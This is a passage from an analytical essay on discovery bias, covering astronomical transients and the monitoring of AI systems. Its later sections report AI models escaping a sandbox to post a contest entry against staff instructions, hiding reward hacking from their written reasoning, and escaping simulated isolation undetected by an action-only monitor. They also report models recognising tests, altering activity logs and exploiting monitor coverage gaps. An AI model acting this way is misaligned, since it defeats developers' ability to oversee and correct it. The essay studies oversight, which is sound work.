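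The survey also missed some of the longest signals, because a source present in every image looks like a permanent feature of the sky. By Carbone and colleagues' formula, the survey would recognize only about 14 percent of bright 2,000-day signals as transients. A detector that looks for changes can therefore miss both very short and very long signals.

Requiring confirmation makes brief signals even harder to find. *Volumetric Survey Speed* (2016) explains that modern surveys commonly require several detections before following up an event, to exclude asteroids and image-processing errors. *Theoretical Models of Optical Transients* assumes that a survey has a 50% chance of detecting an event that lasts three times as long as the interval between visits. If all events were equally common and bright, a survey returning about every three days would find 10 to 100 times as many events lasting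 20 to 30 days as events lasting ten days or less.

If signals release equal energy and p is below 1, the observer's schedule largely determines which signal duration is detected most often. The number detected rises with duration until signals last as long as the gap between checks. Every signal longer than that is active during at least one check, so extra duration only makes it fainter. More frequent checks therefore do not always favour the briefest signals. If all durations were equally common, for example, monthly checks would mostly find month-long signals.

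### Choosing how to watch

An observer also has to choose between measuring a signal's peak and adding up the signal over time. Carbone and colleagues show that a long exposure measures a burst's total signal, not its peak, so an 11-second burst must be 60 times as bright as a steady source for an 11-minute observation to detect it. Similarly, if a building draws ten times its usual power for one hour, the monthly total on its electricity meter rises by only about 1 percent, although a record of peak power would show the surge.

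The table shows which durations each method favours, assuming that signals of every duration begin equally often. It applies to signals that are much shorter than the whole watch and shorter than either the gap between checks or the period over which the detector accumulates the signal.

| Method | If signals are equally loud | If signals release equal totals |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic checks of current strength | Long | Brief if p is above 1, long if p is below 1 |
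| Continuous record of peak strength | Almost no preference | Brief |
| Total accumulated over a period | Long | No preference |

An observer looking for brief signals should watch continuously and record the peak over intervals no longer than the shortest signal that matters. If the observer can only check periodically, as when a developer tests an AI model at set times, the gap between checks should be no longer than that signal's duration, or about a third of it if confirmation takes three checks. Accumulated totals work better for weak, long-lasting signals if the observer compares them with a baseline from before the signal began.

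## What the first discoveries in astronomy were like

Kipping supports his hypothesis with several discoveries that turned out to be unrepresentative of their class. Some of these were unusual for reasons other than loudness, and the first members of some other classes were ordinary. A strong received signal also doesn't prove that the source is loud, because the source may just be close.

### Planets around other stars

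The first confirmed planets outside the solar system orbit a pulsar, PSR B1257+12. Aleksander Wolszczan and Dale Frail announced them in 1992. A pulsar's radio pulses arrive at very regular intervals, but an orbiting planet pulls the pulsar back and forth, so the pulses arrive slightly early and then slightly late. One of these planets has 4.3 times the Earth's mass and orbits every 66.5 days. By Kepler's laws, it moves the pulsar about 500 km each way and shifts the pulses by less than two thousandths of a second.

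These planets had only a weak effect on their star. In the same orbit around a star like the Sun, one of them would change the star's speed by less than a metre per second, too little for astronomers to measure in 1992. They could detect it because the pulsar was an exceptionally good clock. *Post-main-sequence planetary system evolution* (2016) also credits a lucky period of maintenance at the Arecibo radio telescope, which gave Wolszczan the opportunity to search.

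The planets around the pulsar PSR B1257+12 were certainly atypical. Only eight of the 6,052 exoplanets confirmed by December 2025 orbit pulsars, according to Kipping. That count doesn't prove that pulsars rarely have planets, because astronomers have searched many more ordinary stars than pulsars. Better evidence comes from *A search for planetary companions around 800 pulsars* (Niţu, Keith and colleagues, 2022), which found that fewer than 0.5 percent of pulsars could have planets as large as the two bigger ones around PSR B1257+12. The system's third planet has only about 0.02 Earth masses and would have been undetectable for 95 percent of the pulsars studied, so very small pulsar planets could still be common.

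*Implications of the PSR 1257+12 Planetary System for Isolated Millisecond Pulsars* argues that the system resulted from a rare event and is not one of the heaviest members of a common population. Eight similar pulsars had no confirmed planets, although timing could have revealed bodies as small as asteroids. Malmquist bias therefore does not explain why these planets were found first.

Selection effects help to explain the next planets found. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced 51 Pegasi b, a *hot Jupiter*, meaning a giant planet very close to its star. They measured how the star's motion toward and away from the Earth changed the wavelength of its light. A planet moves its star at a speed proportional to the planet's mass and inversely proportional to the square root of its distance from the star. A planet like Jupiter at a twentieth of the Earth's distance from the Sun would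 move the Sun about ten times as fast as Jupiter does. It would also complete an orbit in about four days instead of 12 years, so observers could soon check the result.

Hot Jupiters made up seven of the 22 exoplanets confirmed before 2000, but fewer than 1 percent of Sun-like stars have one. They were loud and atypical, as the hypothesis predicts, but not short-lived. Their loudness also did not guarantee an early discovery. The astronomer Otto Struve had speculated about such planets in 1952, and *One of Everything* (Lacki, Brzycki and colleagues, 2020) attributes part of the 43-year delay to the lack of a systematic search.

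### Supernovae

In 1885 astronomers saw a new star in the Andromeda galaxy, later named S Andromedae. It was the first supernova recorded in another galaxy, but astronomers had no category for supernovae, so they classed it as a nova, a much weaker outburst on the surface of a dead star. Maccarone (2021), in *A Historical Perspective on the Diversity of Explanations for New Classes*, notes that it was about 11 magnitudes, or about 25,000 times, brighter than the novae in that galaxy. A 1912 catalogue of 28 "novae" contained four supernovae.

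S Andromedae was extremely bright for a nova, but probably faint for a supernova of its type. *An Ultraviolet Fe II Image of SN 1885 in M31* infers this partly from its fast fading and reddish colour. *The Extremes of Thermonuclear Supernovae* (2017) reports that it brightened within a few days and changed colour in a way that no later supernova has matched. It was also nearby, and only one supernova since then has been closer, according to *An Emerging Class of Bright, Fast-evolving Supernovae with Low-mass Ejecta* (2010).

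Larger samples allow a proper test of the 3/2 rule. From their nearly complete sample, Li and colleagues calculated that 79 percent of the supernovae found by a search with a fixed brightness threshold should be Type Ia, which are exploding white dwarfs. They checked this against supernovae that their telescope had caught by chance in background galaxies. Of the 46 they could classify, 34 (74 percent) were Type Ia. In early results from another survey, the Palomar Transient Factory, 21 of 29 supernovae (72 percent) were Type Ia.

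The rule predicted the detections well, but the size of the bias is less certain. Type Ia supernovae made up 24 percent of the complete sample, so searches over-represented them about threefold. *The Young Supernova Experiment Data Release 1 (YSE DR1)* (2022) reports a share of about 44 percent in a sample of nearby supernovae that was only about 80 percent complete. If that figure is closer to the true share, searches over-represented them less than twofold.

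### The first gravitational waves

In September 2015 the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, from a pair of merging black holes. The detectors measure a wave's amplitude, which is inversely proportional to the distance to its source, so the number of detections above a given amplitude falls as the cube of that amplitude. This is the 3/2 rule in another form.

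Schutz (2011), in *Networks of gravitational wave detectors and three figures of merit*, used this to predict an even chance that the first signal would be less than 1.26 times the detection threshold. Chen and Holz (2014), in *The Loudest Gravitational Wave Events*, showed that the distribution of signal strengths is the same whatever the masses of the sources, provided that the sources are spread evenly through space. The first signal detected is therefore likely to be barely detectable, even if its source is very loud. Maccarone likewise writes that astronomers usually only "barely" discover new classes of object.

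The actual first signal was stronger than that, at about 24 times the noise. Mould, Moore and Gerosa (2023) estimate in *Calibrating signal-to-noise ratio detection thresholds using gravitational-wave catalogs* that the threshold in LIGO's first observing run was about 10.5. By the cube rule, about 8 percent of detections (4 to 14 percent, given the uncertainty in the threshold) should be at least as strong as the first, so detecting such a strong signal first was lucky but not extraordinary.

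The source was also loud because its black holes were heavy. They had about 36 and 29 times the Sun's mass, more than any stellar-origin black holes measured before. Heavier pairs emit stronger waves, and a pair twice as heavy can be detected in nearly six times the volume. *Imprints of the redshift evolution of double neutron star merger rate* (2018) counts ten black-hole mergers in the first two observing runs, and several had masses similar to the first. The first was therefore fairly typical of detected mergers, although detected mergers are heavier than mergers in general.

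The detectable signal also lasted only about a fifth of a second and ended when the two black holes merged. This resembles Kipping's picture of a source that is loudest at its end, but LIGO can detect a pair of black holes only in their last moments, so any pair it detected would have shown this pattern.

### An interstellar visitor and an ordinary pulsar

The first known interstellar object, 'Oumuamua, was detectable because it came close to the Earth, not because it was bright. A telescope in Hawaii found it in October 2017, five days after it had passed about 24 million km from the Earth. It was at most a few hundred metres long, had no visible tail and shone only by reflected sunlight. Telescopes could follow it for only a few months because it was moving away, but it had probably existed for a very long time.

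It is still unclear whether 'Oumuamua was typical. Gravity alone could not account for its motion, and a 2018 paper cited in *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) examined whether the pressure of sunlight could explain it. The next two interstellar objects found were comets, but that doesn't establish that 'Oumuamua was the exception, because comets give off gas and dust that make them much easier to see. Small inactive bodies could be far more numerous, in which case the two comets are unrepresentative.

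The first pulsar discovered was typical in at least one important respect, the interval between its pulses. Jocelyn Bell Burnell noticed it in 1967 as a series of pulses 1.337 seconds apart. Petroff, Hessels and Lorimer (2019) explain that astronomers found the earliest pulsars through bright individual pulses, and later found fainter ones by searching for regular repetition. The early method therefore favoured strong signals, yet astronomers did not find the extreme pulsars, which rotate hundreds of times a second, until 1982.

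### The Lorimer burst

Lorimer and Narkevic found the fast radio burst in archived data from the Parkes telescope in Australia. The telescope had recorded it in July 2001, during a survey of two small neighbouring galaxies, the Magellanic Clouds. Its receiver had 13 beams, each pointing at a slightly different patch of sky.

When a radio pulse crosses thin gas in space, its low frequencies arrive later than its high ones. The *dispersion measure* measures this delay, and so how much gas the pulse has crossed. The burst's value was 375, about eight to ten times what gas in our galaxy would produce in that direction. Macquart and Ekers (2017), in *FRB event rate counts I*, note that a normal search for sources in our galaxy would have stopped at 25 in that direction. Lorimer's team searched up to 500 because they were looking for pulses from the Magellanic Clouds.

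The burst was almost lost because it was so strong. The telescope stored each measurement as a one or a zero. Ordinary noise produces a random mixture of the two, so the software treated an excess of either as a sign of interference or a fault. The burst produced a run of ones followed by zeros, so the software removed it from the beam in which it was strongest and, as Bailes (2022) recalls in *The discovery and scientific potential of fast radio bursts*, replaced it with synthetic data. The search succeeded only because the burst was also above the detection threshold in neighbouring beams, which were not pointing straight at it. When Bailes and Lorimer disabled the filter, they found the burst was over 100 times the threshold.

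Macquart and Ekers calculated how unlikely it was to find a burst as strong as the Lorimer burst. Its *fluence*, the total signal received over the length of the burst, was at least 150 jansky-milliseconds, compared with 0.55 for the faintest burst that Parkes had found. If bursts fill space evenly, only about 0.02 percent of detections should be that strong. The chance of finding one that strong among the 17 Parkes bursts they list would be about 0.3 percent.

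Other astronomers had good reasons for doubt. According to Bailes, the same data should have contained many weaker bursts, perhaps dozens, but the team found none. *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* (Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes, 2024) adds that over 90 hours of further observation failed to detect a repeat. Parkes then recorded other signals with similar dispersion that clearly came from nearby. Investigators eventually traced these to microwave ovens at the site.

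For more than five years nobody identified another burst that clearly came from outside our galaxy. The next discovery also began with an unusually strong signal. Dan Thornton, a doctoral student, was searching new Parkes data, but interference obscured any bursts. At his supervisor's suggestion he set a high threshold, and he found a burst at 50 times the noise level. He soon found three more, and the publication of all four in 2013 established that the bursts were a real population.

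The signal received from the Lorimer burst was extreme, but the energy the burst emitted has since turned out to be unexceptional. In 2007 it seemed at least ten billion times as luminous as any comparable radio pulse. Lorimer and colleagues now say it is no longer anomalously bright among known fast radio bursts.

Zhang, Hobbs and colleagues (2019), in *A new fast radio burst in the datasets containing the Lorimer burst*, found a burst that the first search had missed, in a recording made four months before the Lorimer burst. Its fluence was only 6.1 jansky-milliseconds, but the first search probably missed it mainly because its dispersion measure was 1,187 and the search had stopped at 500. It was probably much farther away than the Lorimer burst and probably more powerful. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it released about 4.3 × 10³³ joules, compared with a rough figure of 10³³ for the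 Lorimer burst.

Petroff and colleagues suggest that astronomers who reported unexplained radio pulses in 1980 and 1989 could have been the first to detect fast radio bursts, but their instruments were too limited to identify them.

### Discovery bias, belief and filters

Macquart and Ekers attribute the Lorimer burst's extreme strength to discovery bias, which they relate to the *winner's curse*. In the usual form of the curse, random noise lifts a real signal above the detection threshold, so the first measurement is too high and later ones tend to be lower. For example, observers detect a source whose true strength is just below the threshold only when noise makes it look stronger.

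The bias came from real differences between bursts, since noise had little effect on a burst 100 times the detection threshold. Macquart and Ekers argue that a weaker burst would not have appeared in the neighbouring beams, and that nobody would then have searched for others.

But the filter alone cannot explain why the first burst was so strong, because a burst of moderate strength would also have passed the filter and appeared in its main beam. A better explanation is that a signal can need to be much stronger to be believed than to be detected. Astronomers doubted even a very strong burst for years, so they could easily have dismissed a single weak pulse in one beam.

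Astronomers have far fewer usable detections if they believe only strong signals. By the 3/2 rule, only about 3 percent of detections are at least ten times as strong as the detection threshold. In evenly filled space, raising the threshold doesn't change the mix of intrinsically bright and dim sources among the detections, so the first accepted signal is stronger but its source is no more luminous. This matches what happened with the Lorimer burst. A spectacular first signal is therefore weak evidence of an unusual source.

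The other lesson is that a filter can reject a signal for being too strong. Suppose software discards everything above 100 times the detection threshold. By the same rule, it loses only one detection in 1,000, so its operators may never notice. But if people believe only signals at least 50 times the threshold, the filter removes about a third of those. Anyone who runs such a filter should keep what it rejects and test the filter with very strong artificial signals as well as weak ones.

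Including a biased first find can also distort later estimates. Macquart and Ekers estimated the exponent p at 2.6 without the Lorimer burst and 1.2 with it. For a duty cycle of one in a million, Kipping's condition would require loud sources to be about 200 times as luminous as quiet ones if p is 2.6, and 100,000 times if p is 1.2. Macquart and Ekers recommend leaving the burst out. This removes the discovery bias, but it left their estimate very uncertain because it used only nine bursts. The later values of 1.07 and 1.41 from the CHIME telescope are closer to the estimate that included the burst.

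Larger samples have biases too. Bhardwaj, Lee and Ji (2024), in *Selection bias obfuscates the discovery of fast radio burst sources*, examined 23 galaxies that had produced bursts. They divided the range of viewing angles into four parts that should each contain a quarter of such galaxies if viewing angle doesn't affect detection. Eleven were in the most face-on part and only one was in the most edge-on part. Gas in edge-on galaxies probably smears out the bursts, so surveys may be missing about half of them. A first discovery that resembles all the later ones could still be unrepresentative if every search misses the same cases.

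Gamma-ray bursts were discovered because researchers examined signals that a detector wasn't built to find. The United States built the Vela satellites to watch for nuclear tests that violated a treaty. Between 1969 and 1972, the satellites recorded flashes of gamma rays from space, which Ray Klebesadel and colleagues reported in 1973. Lacki and colleagues cite Klebesadel's recollection that the team had searched systematically for unknown gamma-ray flashes to understand the background signals they would have to distinguish from a nuclear test.

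These bursts were bright and brief, although a detector designed to catch explosions was likely to find brief signals. Astronomers long tried to explain them all with a single cause. According to Maccarone, they had at least three: outbursts from highly magnetized neutron stars, mergers of neutron stars and the collapse of massive stars. He expects most new classes to be mixtures of different phenomena, because early data are rarely good enough to tell them apart.

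### How far these cases support a general rule

The table compares the first finds with the three parts of Kipping's hypothesis.

| First find | Was the source loud? | Was it short-lived? | Was it atypical? | What helped observers find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar planets | No | No | Yes | The pulsar's regular pulses |
| 51 Pegasi b | Yes | No | Yes | A fast, quickly repeating motion of its star |
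| S Andromedae | For a nova, but not for a supernova | Yes | Yes | A nearby galaxy |
| First gravitational waves | Yes | Yes | Not among detected mergers | More sensitive detectors |
| 'Oumuamua | No | No, but visible only briefly | Unclear | A close approach to the Earth |
| First pulsar | Not clearly | No | No | Bright individual pulses |
| Lorimer burst | Not among known bursts | The signal was; the source is unknown | No | A signal strong enough to reach several beams |

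Only S Andromedae clearly fits all three parts, and only if it is compared with novae. Many of the first finds in this list were atypical, but the strength of their signals explains only some of these cases.

Seven cases cannot show how often the hypothesis holds, especially since people remember a first discovery partly because it was strange. Suppose astronomers had discovered 50 classes of object, and each first find was a random member of its class. About five of those first finds would still be among the most luminous tenth of their class by chance. Anyone who listed only those five would have an impressive set of examples, even though the discovery process was unbiased.

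More systematic histories of discovery examine how astronomers find new phenomena, not whether the first member found of a new class was typical. *The exploration of the unknown* (2009), which draws on work by the astronomer Martin Harwit, concludes that astronomers are most likely to find new phenomena when a new instrument is at least ten times better than earlier ones in some respect. *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (2016) reports that half of the Hubble Space Telescope's ten leading discoveries were unplanned.

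A fair test would use a list of classes fixed in advance and rank the first object found in each class by luminosity within a sample complete out to some distance. If the first finds were random members of their classes, about half would be above their class's median luminosity, and 15 or more out of 20 would be above it only about 2 percent of the time. Few classes have samples complete enough for this test, so the best evidence for the loudness rule comes from large surveys like the one by Li and colleagues. That survey tested how detections differ from the population, but not which detection came first.

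Individual cases can still disprove a rule without exceptions. The pulsar planets were atypical but did not produce a strong signal, and the first pulsar discovered was typical of its class.

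## How watching AI systems differs from watching the sky

In Kipping's toy model, one observer applies one threshold to a vast number of independent sources, and being observed doesn't change a source. AI systems have several kinds of observer, from the company that built a model to people who read about it in the news, so how much loudness biases a first detection depends on who makes the detection. AI systems are also less independent than the sources in Kipping's model, because there are few developers and many systems are copies of the same model. Some models also behave differently when there are signs of monitoring.

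### Six observers

The table compares six kinds of observer. The last column is a judgement based on how each observer gets its information, because we lack measurements of the detectability exponent p for AI observers.

| Observer | What it sees | Threshold | Usual delay | Influence of loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Instructions, written reasoning, actions and internal traffic | Any recorded step, if someone reads it | Minutes to months | Little, if the logs are complete (p near 0) |
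| Outside evaluator | Its own tests, and whatever the developer shares | A set score or an expert's judgement | Weeks to months | Little within a test |
| Cloud host | Computing time, power, network traffic and payments | An abuse alarm or spending limit | Minutes to weeks | Very strong near the alarm level (large p) |
| Victim | Effects on its own machines or people | Its own alarms, or visible damage | Days or longer | Moderate, because monitoring varies so much between victims |
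| Regulator | Reports that the law requires, and complaints | A legal definition of an incident | Days after the developer finds out | Strong |
| Public | Announcements, news stories and posts | Whatever someone thinks worth publishing | Days to years | Strong, but uneven across countries and languages |

When a developer logs everything, the log records an agent copying one file as completely as an agent copying a million. Louder behaviour is no more likely to be recorded, so p is close to zero. Equal exposure alone does not guarantee this, because the quietest behaviour of interest must also be above the threshold. A log that includes every step meets that condition.

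A cloud host also gives every source equal exposure, but with the opposite result. It meters all its customers in the same way and usually does not see what their programs are doing. If its alarm goes off when a customer's traffic reaches ten times the usual level, the host notices every deployment above that level and none below it, so the first one it detects is certain to have unusually heavy traffic. Astronomers rarely face such a sharp cutoff, because a faint star may be close enough to see. The host does resemble an astronomer more than the other observers do in one respect, because a program needs computing power whether or not anyone is metering it.

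Outside evaluators read their own tests closely but have access to a model for a limited time. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, covered four weeks of AI agent use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). When access is short, detection depends more on how often a behaviour occurs than on how conspicuous it is. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 runs, an evaluator who runs it 1,000 times has about a 1 percent chance of seeing the behaviour, however dramatic it is.

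The victim of an attack sees its effects but not its cause. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the July intruder and that the company shut it out two days after the break-in, but could not tell where it had come from. A victim also knows nothing about attacks on anyone else.

The public learns of an incident only after it has passed most of the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe, and several of those filters favour dramatic incidents. Exposure also differs greatly between countries and languages, which weakens the effect of loudness. But an outsider can detect only behaviour whose effects leave the developer's own systems, and quiet behaviour often has no such effects. A developer and a newspaper could therefore form different impressions of the same population of AI systems, and the developer's would normally be less biased.

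### Recording is not reading

That advantage exists only if someone reads the logs and knows what to look for. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. A developer with complete records can still fail at any of these stages.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure at the first stage. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Tests before deployment did not reveal several kinds of unwanted behaviour, which appeared only when a limited number of OpenAI's staff began using the model.

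In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Staff told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then submitted its entry on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point.

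OpenAI notes that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss such failures. Behaviour that takes an hour of repeated attempts cannot appear in a ten-minute test, just as a month-long survey cannot show that a star varies over a year. As models become more persistent, tests therefore need to run longer, even if they already cover the right subjects.

Outsiders could also see the contest entry. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries, several of which set records. They couldn't tell that the entry resulted from misbehaviour, because the instruction the model had broken was internal to OpenAI.

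Another problem was that many of the controls judged one action at a time. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. In one such case, the model openly stated in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was working around a restriction, but checking single actions was the wrong way to find those statements.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that considers the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This suggests that the new monitor has some loudness bias too. The replay also used only situations that OpenAI already knew about, so it cannot show how well the monitor would detect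 an unfamiliar kind of failure.

Searching old records has similar limits. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an automated search to look for break-ins among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The search found three but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan passed about 2 percent of them to Claude for closer review, which found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Less severe cases may remain, since the search was not designed to rule them out.

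A monitor can also fail without anybody noticing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another topic from the same document, an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

Coverage figures alone do not show how much such gaps matter. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates that 75 to 94 percent of one type of internal agent traffic at OpenAI was eligible for monitoring, along with 99.2 percent of the traffic from its coding tool, Codex. At 75 percent coverage, if some misbehaviour occurred five times at random across the traffic, there would be a 99.9 percent chance that the monitored part included at least one occurrence. But if the misbehaviour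 occurred only in a kind of work that was not monitored, monitoring would never catch it.

Developers usually detect misbehavior sooner than outsiders do. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which the monitoring system flagged a run within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Even when a developer detects a problem quickly, an agent can do a great deal before the developer stops it.

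How a developer chooses which logs to read determines whether loudness bias returns. If reviewers read a random 1 percent of the logs, they miss loud and quiet cases equally often, and p stays at zero. If they read the 1 percent that a program ranks as most suspicious, they find far more cases, but these are the conspicuous ones. A developer that wants to know what its systems usually do also needs to read some logs at random.

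### Disclosure as a threshold

A developer that recognizes a problem still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, three METR researchers, read the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they concluded from those examples that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

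The reviewers' best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend), and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic did not veto or redact the review, although it could have.

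Outsiders can also get a milder impression of a capability spike than insiders do. Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the internal version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

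METR examined these figures as part of an eleven-week study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR had, however, secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Under such an agreement, readers at least learn that the public record is incomplete.

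The delay can also be long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models existing on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later. It still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk had been low.

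These examples all concern one company, and withheld evidence is not always worse than published evidence. In the pilot study of four companies, METR reported that, apart from exceptions it identified, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they must rely on opaque judgement. Selection effects are another reason to publish the evidence, because outsiders cannot correct for a filter they know nothing about.

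Laws can require a developer to disclose an incident, but they have their own thresholds. The table compares two American state laws, the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the model); harm on a catastrophic scale; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit it | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
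| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Amended to follow California's definitions closely | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | At least ten deaths; damage of $100 million; a model sabotaging an order to shut down, or concealing its abilities or actions from monitors; loss of control | Not in force |

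The Hugging Face break-in would probably fall below several of these thresholds. It injured nobody, so California's main triggers would not apply. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act named it as an example of the danger, but it began in a test, and their bill's reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. The EU's rules are the most likely to require a report, because they include cyberattacks.

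A high damage threshold can hide most of a population. Suppose the number of incidents causing more than a given amount of damage is inversely proportional to that amount. For every incident above $100 million, there would be 99 between $1 million and $100 million. A regulator that received reports only of those above $100 million would know little about the typical incident, even if every developer obeyed the law.

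Some reporting triggers, such as a model deceiving its developer or hiding its actions, do not require harm. These are the most useful for finding quiet cases. But a developer can report deception only after noticing it, so the regulator gets no report of deception that the developer's monitoring misses.

### Sources that react to observation

An AI system's behaviour can depend on monitoring, whereas a star's brightness does not depend on whether astronomers are looking at it. Training can change what the system reveals, and the system can also respond to signs that it is being watched.

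Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example of the first. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of reward hacking, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61 percent. But the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

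Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the model's written reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. An observer who relied on the written reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming less common.

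The penalty probably caused the change, because discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning. The model need not have known about any observer, since training made reasoning that mentioned shortcuts less likely. Anthropic has faced this problem as well as Google, as thezvi lists exposure of written reasoning to grading pressure among the topics in Anthropic's report.

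Reactions of this kind break an assumption behind the detectability exponent, that loudness and exposure are independent. Suppose instead that a source gets quieter as its exposure rises, with loudness falling as exposure^(−b). The signal received then grows only as exposure^(1−b), and the exponent becomes

p ÷ (1 − b)

This is original analysis, and b is unknown for any real AI system. For example, if p is 1/2 and b is 2/3, the new exponent is 3/2. For sources with a duty cycle of one in 100, the loudness ratio needed to dominate detections then falls from 10,000 to about 22. If b reaches 1, closer watching gives no stronger signal. Observers would then first find the systems that are loudest even when watched, or those that react least.

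The problem remains even when logs are complete. If a model can do something without writing down its reasoning, a reviewer who reads the whole log will learn less than if the model had written that reasoning down.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured several such changes. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

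One property is a system's need to reason in writing. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

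AISI also told models to try to escape simulated isolated environments while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest environment, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all cases that required the most complex actions. An observer relying on it would therefore see mostly elaborate escapes and might wrongly conclude that simple ones were rare.

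Some models also respond to signs that they are being watched. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching, 凤凰网科技 reports. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. A model can consider this without acting differently, but if it behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

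METR (2026) raised this concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It thought recognition of tests might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had also failed to catch some minor misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as one limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

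METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence against obvious misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against misbehaviour that is hard to notice, because the people who would have reported an incident were mostly victims and the public.

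Monitoring remains useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Rein writes that recent incidents left much evidence in reasoning and logs. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their activity, but their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. However, AISI sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

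Developers change AI systems in response to what they detect, which changes the population that later observers study. OpenAI used the failures it found to improve its tests and its model. If training removes only the behaviour that a test detects, the behaviour that the test misses remains. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether developers have only taught their models to do well on alignment tests. A clean result on a test that a developer has trained against is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on a new test.

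### Few developers and many copies

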